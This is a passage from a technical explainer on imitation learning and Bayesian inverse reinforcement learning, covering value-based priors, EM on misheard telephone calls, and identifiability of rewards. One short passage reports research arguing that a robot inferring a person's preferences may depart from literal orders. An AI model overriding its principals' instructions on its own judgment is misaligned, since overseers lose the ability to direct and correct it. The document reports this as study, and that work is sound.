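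The proof can probably be repaired. An undemonstrated action contributes no logarithm to the objective, so its probability can safely reach zero. The probability of a demonstrated action can never get close to zero, because that would sharply lower the objective, which the algorithm never does. So one could define stationary points by the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for optimality under constraints that allows probabilities of zero. Syed and Schapire already use these conditions to derive the update for a single time step. A complete proof would still have to handle ties such as the one between D and E, where the update has many equally good solutions.

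Even with this repair, the theorem would not give a rate of convergence. Noll derives a worst-case rate for EM under additional conditions, but that analysis does not automatically apply to this algorithm. The theorem also does not bound how many demonstrations the learner needs to get close to the demonstrator's policy, or guarantee anything about the reward that the estimated policy earns.

The form of the objective does give a modest guarantee about reward. If the algorithm starts from the behaviour-cloned policy, which maximises the likelihood, the likelihood term cannot rise. The objective as a whole cannot fall, so the final policy must have at least as high a value in the modelling MDP as the cloned policy. But this value is calculated from the designer's assumed rewards, and it can rise while the true reward falls.

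### When the transition probabilities are unknown

The algorithm as described so far needs to know the probability that each action leads to each new state. Syed and Schapire show that it can estimate these probabilities along with the policy if the designer splits each step in two. Taking action a in state s leads with certainty to an artificial state, (s, a). There the "actions" are the possible next states, and choosing one leads to it with certainty. The "policy" in the artificial state therefore consists of the unknown transition probabilities, and the counts of recorded transitions serve as its action counts. An extra state with a reward of minus infinity rules out meaningless combinations, such as choosing a next state before choosing an action.

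This makes the problem much larger. A task with 100 states and 10 actions becomes one with about 1,100 states, 110 actions and twice as many steps. It also changes the meaning of the prior, which, as Syed and Schapire note, now favours policies and transition probabilities that jointly have high value. The learner therefore assumes that the demonstrator seeks reward and also that the environment tends to provide it.

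The same mathematics applies to the single-choice example, which shows how strong this optimism can be. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action, which has led three times to a state worth 0 and once to a state worth 1. With α = 2, the learner estimates the probability of reaching the state worth 1 as 0.37 rather than the observed 0.25. If there is also a third state, worth 3, the learner gives it a probability of 0.25, although the action has never led there.

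The update treats untried actions even more favourably. The hopping robot's demonstrator never lurched, so the record contains no evidence that lurching causes a fall. If the current policy gives lurching any probability, the update sets the transition probabilities so that a lurch always leads to the most valuable state available. The prior was useful in this example because the modelling MDP included the knowledge that lurching is dangerous, which the learner no longer has. A designer who knows even roughly what actions do is probably better off fixing the transition probabilities in advance.

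### Later work on the same objective

In 2007, Syed and Schapire were trying to prove that the algorithm always finds the global optimum. They were also developing a version for tasks with no fixed end, and planned to replace the tables of probabilities with function approximation, which large state spaces require. Syed's 2010 thesis contains none of these results. Others appear to have done little direct follow-up, although similar objectives have since emerged from different lines of research.

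One comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy that becomes deterministic too early may stop exploring. To prevent this, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* adds to the value a small multiple of the logarithm of every action's probability in every state. This has the same form as Syed and Schapire's objective for a demonstrator who took every action equally often in every state. In this special case, for tasks without a fixed end, stationary points have nearly optimal value if the added term is small and the starting states provide enough coverage. *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) analyses the same kind of term for a method that carries part of each update over into the next. Neither analysis covers real demonstrations, where action counts are unequal and many are zero, and the trap in the example with D and E depends on those zeros.

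The other similar objective comes from training language models. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) adds a model's expected reward to the average log-likelihood of demonstrations, multiplied by a constant, μ. Dividing Syed and Schapire's objective by α gives the same expression, with μ equal to the number of demonstrations divided by α. The policy is now a neural network, and training follows the gradient of both terms at once. This raises the probability of the model's own outputs in proportion to their reward, and also raises the probability of the demonstrated outputs. In post-training, developers want the model to earn the reward and use the demonstrations to keep it close to known good behaviour, whereas Syed and Schapire treat the reward only as a guess about why the demonstrator behaved as it did.

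## Tests in mazes and on telephone dialogues

Syed and Schapire tested the value-based prior in simulated mazes, where they knew the demonstrator's policy exactly and could measure a learner's errors directly. Syed later tested it on calls from real people to a company's telephone directory, where a speech recogniser sometimes got their words wrong.

### The mazes

Each maze was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, with the start in one corner and a large reward in the opposite corner. The walker could move in the four compass directions, but each move had a 30% chance of ending in a random adjacent cell. Obstacles occupied 15% of the cells. The walker could pass through them, but each carried a penalty that was on average two-thirds the size of the reward, so two average penalties outweighed the reward. The task lasted 90 steps, and the shortest route took 58.

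The demonstrator followed a policy that was optimal for the maze with its obstacles. The learners knew the location and size of the goal reward but nothing about the obstacles. In their modelling MDP, the optimal policy was therefore to head straight for the goal, so the demonstrator's detours made it look good but imperfect.

With 900 cells and 90 steps, a policy that can change from step to step needs separate action probabilities for 81,000 combinations of cell and step. One demonstration visits 90 of them. Some combinations are impossible because the walker could not reach the cell by that step, but a learner with a few dozen demonstrations still has no data for most of the 81,000.

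Syed and Schapire scored each learner by the root-mean-square difference between its action probabilities and the demonstrator's, averaged over 50 mazes. They published the results as curves, without a table of values.

### Why every action had a twin

In most cells, one action was much better than the others. A prior that favours high-value policies then favours the optimal policy almost exclusively. So does the Dirichlet prior based on the work of Price and Boutilier, which adds imaginary observations of the optimal actions. Syed and Schapire did not expect their prior to have an advantage in this case, so they gave every action a duplicate with the same effect. Each state then had at least two optimal actions, and the demonstrator picked one at random and always used it in that state.

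This change favours the value-based prior. The twins are like the two equally long routes around the table. The Dirichlet prior initially splits its imaginary observations between them, while a learner with the value-based prior needs only one visit to rule out the twin that the demonstrator does not use. If the demonstrator had switched between twins at random, the Dirichlet prior would have had the advantage.

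Twins are artificial, but people have habits that don't affect the outcome, such as the wording they use to confirm a name. The mazes test whether a learner can pick up such habits. They provide less evidence about how the two priors compare when one action is clearly best.

### Results in the mazes

The value-based prior improved the estimate at every prior weight α that Syed and Schapire tried, over a range of three orders of magnitude. This matters because they have no principled rule for choosing α. Part of this robustness probably arises because the demonstrator always took the same action in a given state. Simple counting is therefore exactly right in any state visited at least once, and the prior can help only in unvisited states. There, the MAP estimate gives the best action all the probability, however small α is. A demonstrator whose choices varied would be a harder test of robustness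 to α.

With few demonstrations, the Dirichlet prior was more accurate than the value-based prior for some settings, but it fell behind as the data increased. Syed and Schapire attribute the reversal to the imaginary observations, which keep pulling the estimate towards an even split between twins. They do not explain the early lead, but hedging may account for it. In an unvisited state, a learner that gives each twin a probability of 0.5 has a total squared error of 0.5. The update for the value-based prior instead puts all the probability on one twin, so its error is 0 if it guesses correctly and 2 if it does not, for an average of 1.

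The value-based prior fared less well against the hybrid method of Henderson and colleagues, which ranks actions by both estimated reward and how often the demonstrator chose them. The hybrid method does not need to know the transition probabilities, so Syed and Schapire made their own learner estimate them too. At first, the value-based prior did worse than no prior, and it gained an advantage only with more data. In 2007 they suspected that poor early estimates of the transitions caused this, and Syed states it as the cause in the thesis. The prior's tendency to assume that actions lead to valuable states, described earlier, would make such estimates worse. Syed and Schapire also caution that the hybrid method may not have been designed for this kind of task, so its results here may not reflect its general usefulness.

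They did not test the Boltzmann prior of Fern and colleagues, which would have been an interesting rival.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

To see how much the prior depends on a good demonstrator, Syed and Schapire made optimal policies worse by replacing the best action with a random one in some states and adding random noise to the action probabilities. They formed three groups of 50 policies, ten from each of five mazes, with average values of 89.6%, 80.9% and 72.9% of the optimum.

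The estimates got worse as the demonstrator's value fell, as Syed and Schapire had already reported in their 2006 abstract. The prior still helped when the demonstrator achieved about 80% of the optimal value, but Syed and Schapire claim no benefit for the lowest group.

The demonstrator can be noticeably suboptimal before the prior stops helping. However, the 80% figure is not a general threshold, because adding the same reward to every step would raise all the percentages without changing how anyone behaves.

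All of these tests measure how accurately the learner copies the demonstrator, which can differ greatly from how much reward it earns. A learner that always chose the wrong twin would take the same path through the maze as the demonstrator and earn the same reward, but have the largest possible error.

### Learning from calls that a machine misheard

The telephone directory served a company with many thousands of employees. A caller gave a name, and the system could ask about the person's location and whether to ring the office or the cell phone. The aim was to build a simulated caller for testing new versions of the system. Syed and Williams first built one without a prior, in work from 2008 presented in *Using Automatically Transcribed Dialogs to Learn User Models* (2016). Syed added the value-based prior in the thesis.

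The learner did not have an exact record of what callers had done. In one example, a caller asks for John Doe and the recogniser outputs "Jane Roe". The system asks whether to ring Jane Roe's office or cell phone. The caller objects and repeats the name, but the recogniser outputs only "no". The transcript is missing both the caller's action and the reason for it.

Syed therefore distinguishes the recorded state, which is the system's last prompt, from the true state, which also includes whether the system has the right name, whether it has the right type of phone, and whether the caller has given a location. With 14 prompts and eight combinations of these three facts, there are 112 true states. Callers have 13 possible actions, after grouping all names together. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so 12 of them are free, and the model has 12 × 112 = 1,344 parameters if callers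 behave the same way at every turn. If their probabilities could differ at each of the ten turns allowed, as in the algorithm Syed describes, there would be 13,440.

The data consisted of 461 real calls, 315 for training and 146 for testing. Even if every training call had lasted the full ten turns, they would have supplied only 3,150 actions for estimating the 1,344 parameters.

### From noisy transcripts to expected counts

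The learner handles the missing information with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current policy to compute the probability of each true state and action at each turn, then sums these probabilities over all calls to get expected counts. The M-step fits a new policy to the expected counts as if they were observed counts.

The E-step requires the recogniser's error rate. Syed and Williams measured this on 50 training calls that they transcribed by hand, and assumed that a misheard action is equally likely to be recorded as any of the others. Suppose the recogniser is right 88% of the time and produces each of the 12 wrong actions 1% of the time. Suppose also that, in some state, the current policy gives action X a probability of 0.02, action Y 0.90 and the rest 0.08 in total. If the transcript shows X, the weights for X, Y and the rest are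 0.02 × 0.88 = 0.0176, 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0090 and 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008. Rescaled to add up to one, these are about 0.64, 0.33 and 0.03, so the turn adds 0.64 to the count for X and 0.33 to the count for Y. The full calculation also uses what happened earlier and later in the call.

Without a prior, the M-step is easy, because the best policy is again the table of frequencies. With the value-based prior, the learner has to maximise

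Σ C(s, a, t) · log π(a | s, t) + αV(π),

where C(s, a, t) is the expected count. This is the earlier objective with expected counts in place of real ones, and the earlier algorithm is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, whereas EM requires a true maximum at every M-step.

Syed solves this problem with the expectation/conditional maximisation (ECM) algorithm, which replaces one difficult maximisation with several easy ones. After each E-step, the learner updates the policy one time step at a time, from last to first, holding the rest of the policy fixed. It then returns to the E-step without waiting for the policy to converge. As Meng (2006) explains in *EM Algorithm*, ECM keeps EM's main advantage, that no iteration can lower the objective, though it typically needs more iterations. Like EM, it can stop at a local maximum.

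Noise also makes one theoretical problem less serious. The convergence proof for the original algorithm assumes that every action keeps a positive probability, an assumption that often fails when an action has a count of zero. With noisy transcripts, any action might have been misheard as the one recorded, so every action that the current policy allows has an expected count above zero, except in situations that no recorded call could have reached.

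### Results on real calls

Syed's prior used a simple reward function that penalised long calls. The callers' true actions came from manual transcripts. The test score was the log probability the model gave to those actions, averaged per call, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Training calls | Test calls |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from manual transcripts | −2.87 | −3.73 |
| EM with the value-based prior | −3.95 | −4.15 |
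| EM alone | −3.90 | −4.33 |
| Counting from automatic transcripts | −4.60 | −5.80 |

On the test calls, EM alone scored 0.60 below manual transcription, and the prior closed 0.18 of that gap. If the logarithms are natural, the model with the prior gave a typical test call about 20% more probability than EM alone did. Most of the gain over counting from automatic transcripts came from EM itself. Counting treated the recogniser's mistakes as correct and ignored the hidden parts of the state.

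The prior made the fit to the training calls slightly worse, which is normal for a method that prevents overfitting. Suppose that 80% of callers confirm a name in some state, but only one of the two in the training data does. Counting puts the probability of confirming at 0.5, and a prior that favours short calls might raise it to 0.65. The average score per action then falls from −0.69 to −0.74 on the two training calls, but the expected score on new callers rises from −0.69 to −0.55. In Syed's experiment, however, a lower training score was not guaranteed, because EM maximises the probability of the noisy transcripts, while the score uses the true actions.

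This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from a single split of the calls into training and test sets. The EM scores are averages over 50 runs that differed only in their random starting points, so they do not show how much the result depends on which calls were in the test set. Syed reports that both versions of EM beat automatic transcripts in all 50 runs, but not how often EM with the prior beat EM alone. The thesis also does not state the weight given to the prior or how it was chosen. Another experiment, with simulated calls, tested EM without the prior, so it does not show whether the prior helps.

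### Larger problems and neural networks

Both tests used tables of probabilities, so neither shows how the prior would work with a neural network, where changing the policy in one state also changes it in others.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) combined rewards and demonstrations at a much larger scale, although they did not test the value-based prior. They trained a neural network on about 60 years of simulated driving, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A penalty also discouraged the network from departing from the behaviour of a second network, trained by behaviour cloning on 30 minutes of human driving.

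When the trained network drove among replayed recordings of human traffic, it caused collisions in 0.7% of tests, compared with 2.1% for a network trained on the reward alone. But it left the road more often, in 1.4% of tests compared with 0.6%. With only ten minutes of human data, the rate of all collisions, including those the network did not cause, rose from 2.7% to 3.9%.

Unlike Syed and Schapire's counts, which affect the choice of action only in visited states, the penalty also influences the driver in states the humans never visited, because the cloned network gives probabilities for every state. Its predictions in those unvisited states may be poor.

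Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a similar combination to simulate traffic for testing self-driving software, much as Syed wanted simulated callers for testing telephone systems. Their simulated drivers scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for drivers trained on rewards alone. A larger model trained by imitation alone scored 0.766 but ran at about a tenth of the speed. With that much human driving data available, adding rewards made the simulation faster but not more realistic than the best imitation.

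## Priors over the reward function itself

With a value-based prior, the designer specifies one reward function, which the demonstrations cannot change. In Syed and Schapire's mazes, the modelling MDP contained the goal but no obstacles. The learner never inferred that obstacles carried a penalty, however often the demonstrator walked around them. A learner can instead treat the reward function as unknown, assign each candidate a prior probability, and update these probabilities from the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring rewards from behaviour, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

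Their learner needs a prior over reward functions, P(R), and a model of how a demonstrator with reward function R would act. They assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

Here Q(s, a) is the action's Q-value under R, as in the Boltzmann prior of Fern and colleagues, and the sum runs over all actions a′. The number β expresses confidence in the demonstrator. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of every recorded choice:

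P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Π P(a | s, R).

The prior can express general knowledge about a task. A designer who knows nothing about the rewards can treat every value between two limits as equally likely. If most states probably don't matter, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution keeps most rewards near zero. For a task with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, because a few states are worth a lot and the rest very little. They also built a prior for adventure games in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. For example, picking up the treasure is worth the same whether or not a door is locked. In their tests, this prior gave more accurate reward estimates than a uniform or Gaussian one.

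### A choice between two possible rewards

Suppose one of two actions, A and B, is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and the learner considers each equally likely to be the better one. With β = 1, the demonstrator picks the better action with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731. The demonstrator picks A three times and B once. If A is better, the probability of these choices is 0.731³ × 0.269, or 0.105. If B is better, it is 0.269³ × 0.731, or 0.014. The posterior probability that A is better is therefore 0.105/(0.105 + 0.014), or 0.881.

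A learner that always chooses A now has an expected reward of 0.881, while the demonstrator averages 0.731. Behaviour cloning would choose A three times out of four, for an expected reward of 0.690. The Bayesian learner does better because it treats the single B as a probable mistake and does not repeat it.

The learner outperforms the demonstrator by combining several choices. After one demonstration, it can only repeat what it saw, so its expected reward is 0.731, the same as the demonstrator's. After two As and two Bs, it has no evidence about which option is better, and its expected reward is 0.5. Averaged over all the records that four choices can produce, its expected reward is 0.822.

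Ramachandran and Amir prove that the learner can find the policy with the highest average value over the posterior by computing the posterior mean of each reward, here 0.881 for A and 0.119 for B, and finding the optimal policy for those means. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, so it is linear in the rewards. Its average value over the posterior is therefore its value under the average reward function. In larger tasks, this saves the learner from comparing every policy under every possible reward function.

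A learner that aims to copy the demonstrator can use the same posterior. It averages the demonstrator's possible policies instead of the rewards, and predicts that the next choice will be A with probability 0.881 × 0.731 + 0.119 × 0.269, or 0.676.

### From beliefs about rewards to beliefs about policies

A prior over rewards, together with a model of how people plan, implies a prior over policies:

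P(π) = Σ P(R) · P(π | R), with the sum over all candidate reward functions.

In the example, half the prior probability goes to a policy that chooses A 73.1% of the time, and half to one that chooses A 26.9% of the time. The value-based prior fits the same formula, with all the probability on one modelling reward and P(π | R) proportional to exp(αV(π)).

Fixing the modelling reward requires the designer to decide in advance which action is better. With α = 2 and the same record, the value-based prior raises the estimated probability of A from 0.75 to 0.82 if the designer favours A, and lowers it to 0.63 if the designer favours B. The Bayesian learner uses the data to infer which action is better, but its prior gives no probability to policies outside its list. If the demonstrator chooses A 60% of the time, the learner will keep predicting 73.1% however many choices it sees. The value-based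 prior gives some weight to every policy, so its estimate would approach 60%.

Inferring the reward can also help a learner choose actions in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The hopping robot's demonstrations contain four hops and no visit to posture B at the first step. Suppose the learner knows what hopping and lurching do, and initially considers it equally likely that the demonstrator gets its reward of 1 for either action. With β = 1, the two hops at the last step make hopping 7.4 times as likely as lurching to be the rewarded action. The two at the first step multiply that ratio by only 3.1, because a demonstrator who liked lurching could also hop first and lurch later. Together, the four hops raise the probability that hopping earns the reward to 0.96, so the learner hops in posture B too. With a value-based prior, the designer had to supply the preference for hopping.

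*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) makes the prior less rigid by placing it on rewards and policies jointly. In one version, β is unknown and has its own prior. The learner can then treat a demonstrator who chooses A 60% of the time as having β = 0.41 and predict its behaviour correctly.

But they consider the Boltzmann formula "rather awkward and hard to justify", and offer an alternative that starts from policies. The learner first estimates the demonstrator's policy from the record. It then uses a prior on how far the demonstrator probably falls short of optimal, and gives probability to the reward functions that would make the shortfall that small. Suppose the estimated policy chooses A 80% of the time and B otherwise. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the demonstrator loses 0.2 compared with the best policy. If the values are reversed,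 it loses 0.8. A learner that is sure the loss is below 0.5 therefore concludes that A is better, without needing a formula for how mistakes arise.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the version with unknown β on sets of random tasks, each with its own reward function and one demonstration of 50 steps. A simpler method that assumed one reward function for all tasks found policies that outperformed the demonstrator. A method that treated the reward functions as different but related did even better, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. The simulated demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, as the learner assumed.

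### Computing the posterior

Apart from small examples, the posterior has no convenient formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their PolicyWalk algorithm takes a random walk through the possible reward functions, proposing a small change at each step and accepting or rejecting it based on how the posterior probability would change. Over time it visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited functions estimates the posterior mean. Each proposal needs new Q-values, which normally means solving the MDP again. PolicyWalk saves time by keeping the current optimal policy and recomputing it only when the new rewards make another policy better.

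For a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states, provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks as the task grows. Multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so they say this condition is not really a restriction, but with β fixed, smaller rewards make the assumed demonstrator noisier. Under the condition, the likelihoods of any two reward functions differ by at most a constant factor, however large the task. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the sharply peaked posteriors that a long record from a good demonstrator should produce.

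The experiments used random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that had not quite finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian learner recovered more accurate rewards and better policies than an earlier, non-Bayesian algorithm. Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, so the method can tolerate at least some errors in its model of the demonstrator.

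Later researchers have tried to avoid solving the MDP repeatedly. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate Q-values first and derive the rewards from them. Getting from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but the reverse takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected Q-value of the best next action).

If an action has a Q-value of 10, the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 8, and γ is 0.9, the reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8.

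QVIRL trains a neural network to output a mean and a standard deviation for every Q-value, along with information about how the Q-values are correlated. The correlations matter because a demonstrator's choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, so raising all the Q-values in a state by the same amount fits the demonstrations equally well. Training makes the demonstrated actions probable and penalises reward distributions that are far from the prior. The result approximates the posterior and takes much less computation than drawing a set of samples.

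Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, a slow sampling method used as a reference, and AVRIL, an earlier approximation that keeps only one estimate of each Q-value. They used 100 random grids of 64 cells, with five demonstrations of five steps each.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% intervals | Policy score (0 = random, 100 = optimal) |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
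| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

A well-calibrated method should have about 90% of the true rewards inside its 90% intervals. QVIRL achieves this, but AVRIL is far too confident. QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from pixels, which no Bayesian method for inferring rewards had done. From 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 19.1 and 597 for behaviour cloning. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method without a posterior, scored 20.0 and 740, so the Bayesian approach did not improve on its play in these games.

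A posterior over rewards can also help a designer choose a cautious policy or decide where to ask for more demonstrations. The policy that is best for the mean reward can do badly under some reward functions that are still plausible, so a cautious designer may prefer one that does well in the worst tenth of cases. In the grids, QVIRL's cautious policies raised the average for that worst tenth only from 49.0 to 49.7, while the average over all cases fell from 106.4 to 89.6. Choosing where to ask for more demonstrations worked better. In a simulated lunar landing task, QVIRL learned much faster when it requested demonstrations from informative starting points than from random ones.

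Others are trying to make sampling itself faster, for example by running it in parallel (*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, 2026). But better computation cannot correct a wrong model of the demonstrator. Bajgar and colleagues used Boltzmann-rational demonstrators in both the grids and the Atari games, so their results show how well QVIRL works when its assumption about the demonstrator is true.

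### Priors from language models and instructions

A few demonstrations are usually consistent with many reward functions. If a robot arm carries a cup low over a table and well away from a laptop, the person guiding it may care about the height, the laptop or both. An instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" would help distinguish these possibilities. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark which parts of the state are relevant, given a demonstration and an instruction. Training then penalises a reward function that changes when only the irrelevant parts change. If the instruction is vague, the language model also uses the demonstration to clarify it.

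*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write candidate reward functions as code, then improves them by evolutionary search to fit an expert's behaviour. The researchers report accurate rewards and strong policies in simulated robot control, a grid world with language instructions, and tasks on an Android phone. A person can read the resulting code and look for mistakes, which is hard to do with a neural network. GRACE does not compute a posterior over rewards, but the language model's knowledge acts as an informal prior by making some reward functions easier to find than others.

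Such a prior can also mislead the learner. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a prior reward function and learns a correction from people's comparisons of behaviours. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, a reward written by a language model was the best of three priors. In simulated walking, the language model's reward used the right quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but combined them in a way that rewarded standing still. Learning was slower than with a simple prior that rewarded only an upright torso, because the correction first had to cancel part of the language model's reward.

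### A demonstrator with a consistent bias

In the example with A and B, the learner surpassed the demonstrator because its assumption about the demonstrator's mistakes was correct. Suppose instead that the demonstrator has a fixed bias and chooses the worse action 75% of the time, like someone who keeps giving in to a temptation. The learner still assumes that the more frequent action is the better one. With a long record, it becomes almost certain that the worse action is better, always chooses it, and earns 0. The demonstrator earns 0.25, as would a learner that copied the demonstrator's action frequencies.

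More data makes this worse. After one demonstration the learner earns 0.25 on average, the same as the demonstrator. After four, there is a 74% chance that it has seen the worse action at least three times, and its expected reward falls to 0.16. After a hundred it is almost certain to earn nothing, and the error can't be detected from its posterior.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the same trade-off for a robot that receives orders. It shows that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences can always outperform one that follows orders literally. But the inferring robot's performance degrades when its model of what the person cares about, or of how rational the person is, is wrong. If each choice of A or B were an order, the inferring robot would do better than the obedient one with the first demonstrator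 and worse with the biased one. The paper suggests that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience.

Some departures from the Boltzmann formula are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, a learner using the formula finds a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator's most likely action in every state is optimal. The probabilities of the other actions do not matter, so a demonstrator who picks the best of three actions 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time is acceptable. The biased demonstrator fails this condition. Skalse and Abate also show that a learner that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator is not robust to any misspecification.

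### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Even a learner with a correct model of the demonstrator may be unable to infer the reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. If an optimal demonstrator always chooses A over B, then A may be worth 1 and B 0, A may be worth 100 and B 0, or both may be worth 0. An algorithm needs some further preference to choose among these reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy and that policy is optimal, so the algorithm contained an implicit prior.

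Ramachandran and Amir give a richer example. A demonstrator keeps returning to state 1, from which the next move leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It may like state 1 itself, or it may return there to reach state 2 or state 3.

If the learner only needs to act in the same environment, it may not need to know which reward function is the true one. It can return to state 1 and collect whatever the demonstrator was collecting. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, with unlimited data and a correct model, every reward function that fits the demonstrator's behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If state 1 no longer leads to state 3, a learner that wrongly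 believes the demonstrator likes state 2 will keep going there without gaining any reward.

The same change can resolve the ambiguity if the learner sees how the demonstrator responds to it. A demonstrator who likes state 3 will stop visiting state 1, while one who likes state 2 will not. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that a learner free to choose the transition probabilities can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, and that the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that when demonstrators balance reward against randomness in their choices, observing them in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant.

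Few learners can change a demonstrator's environment at will. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a more practical setting, where a learner performs a series of tasks for a person. Whenever the learner surprises the person by acting suboptimally, the person demonstrates what it should have done. The demonstrations therefore come from the tasks where the learner's remaining uncertainty has caused a mistake.

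### Separating what people want from how they err

Varied environments do not help if the learner is also unsure how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Suppose the learner gives a 10% prior probability to a perverse demonstrator, who picks the worse action 73.1% of the time. After three As and one B, the probability that A is better is 0.80, instead of the 0.88 it would be without that possibility. If A remains the more frequent choice as the record grows, this probability approaches 0.9 rather than 1. A rational demonstrator who prefers A and a perverse one who prefers B behave identically, so no amount of data can change their relative probability. With a 50% prior on perversity, the learner would learn nothing about which action is better.

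*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalizes this argument. It models a person as a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns reward functions into policies and includes all the person's biases. Even perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour reveals only the policy that the two produce together. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that policy regardless.

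If a learner assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever policy it chooses, some reward function that fits the evidence would make it lose at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would. With A and B, for example, no policy can guarantee more than 0.5.

The usual remedy in statistics is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. For any observed policy, three absurd explanations are then about as simple as an explanation can be:

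- The person has no preferences and behaves this way regardless.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does.

Each program needs little more than a description of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that a realistic explanation would be longer because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their argument about opposite rewards is more exact. Reversing the sign of every reward, and adding an instruction to the planner to reverse it back, produces the same behaviour with a program of almost the same length. A learner therefore can't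 use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

This doesn't refute Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which already assumes a planner. The Boltzmann formula rules out the perverse demonstrator by assumption. The argument shows that this assumption is essential and that demonstrations alone cannot justify it.

### How much a small error matters

A formula is unlikely to describe human behaviour exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an error close to the maximum in the inferred rewards under the Boltzmann formula, or under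 any other model in which behaviour varies continuously with rewards.

A near tie shows how this can happen. If A is worth 0.001 more than B, a demonstrator with β = 1 chooses A 50.025% of the time. If B is worth 0.001 more, it chooses A 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in the frequencies reverses the learner's conclusion, and the distance between the two reward functions is 1. But choosing the wrong action reduces the reward by only 0.001. The distance ignores the scale of rewards, so a large distance may have little practical effect.

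Errors in the discount factor are more serious. Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct rewards, however small the error, although they had supposed in 2022 that it would. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and the correct one is 0.94. Adding a reward of 950 for entering some state and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later changes nothing at 0.95, because 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, so the learner has no evidence against these extra rewards. At 0.94, they add 950 − 940 = 10 to the value of each visit, which could easily outweigh a true reward of 1. Small errors in the transition probabilities can have a similar effect.

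With enough data, a learner that keeps using its own discount factor in the same environment would still choose the demonstrator's most frequent actions. The error in the discount factor matters when someone uses the inferred rewards with a different discount factor or treats them as a description of what the demonstrator wants. An error in β is less harmful because it changes the inferred size of the rewards but not the ranking of policies. With little data, it can still make the learner overconfident. After seeing the demonstrator choose A three times and B once, a learner that assumes β = 2 would put the probability that A is better at 0.98 rather than 0.88.

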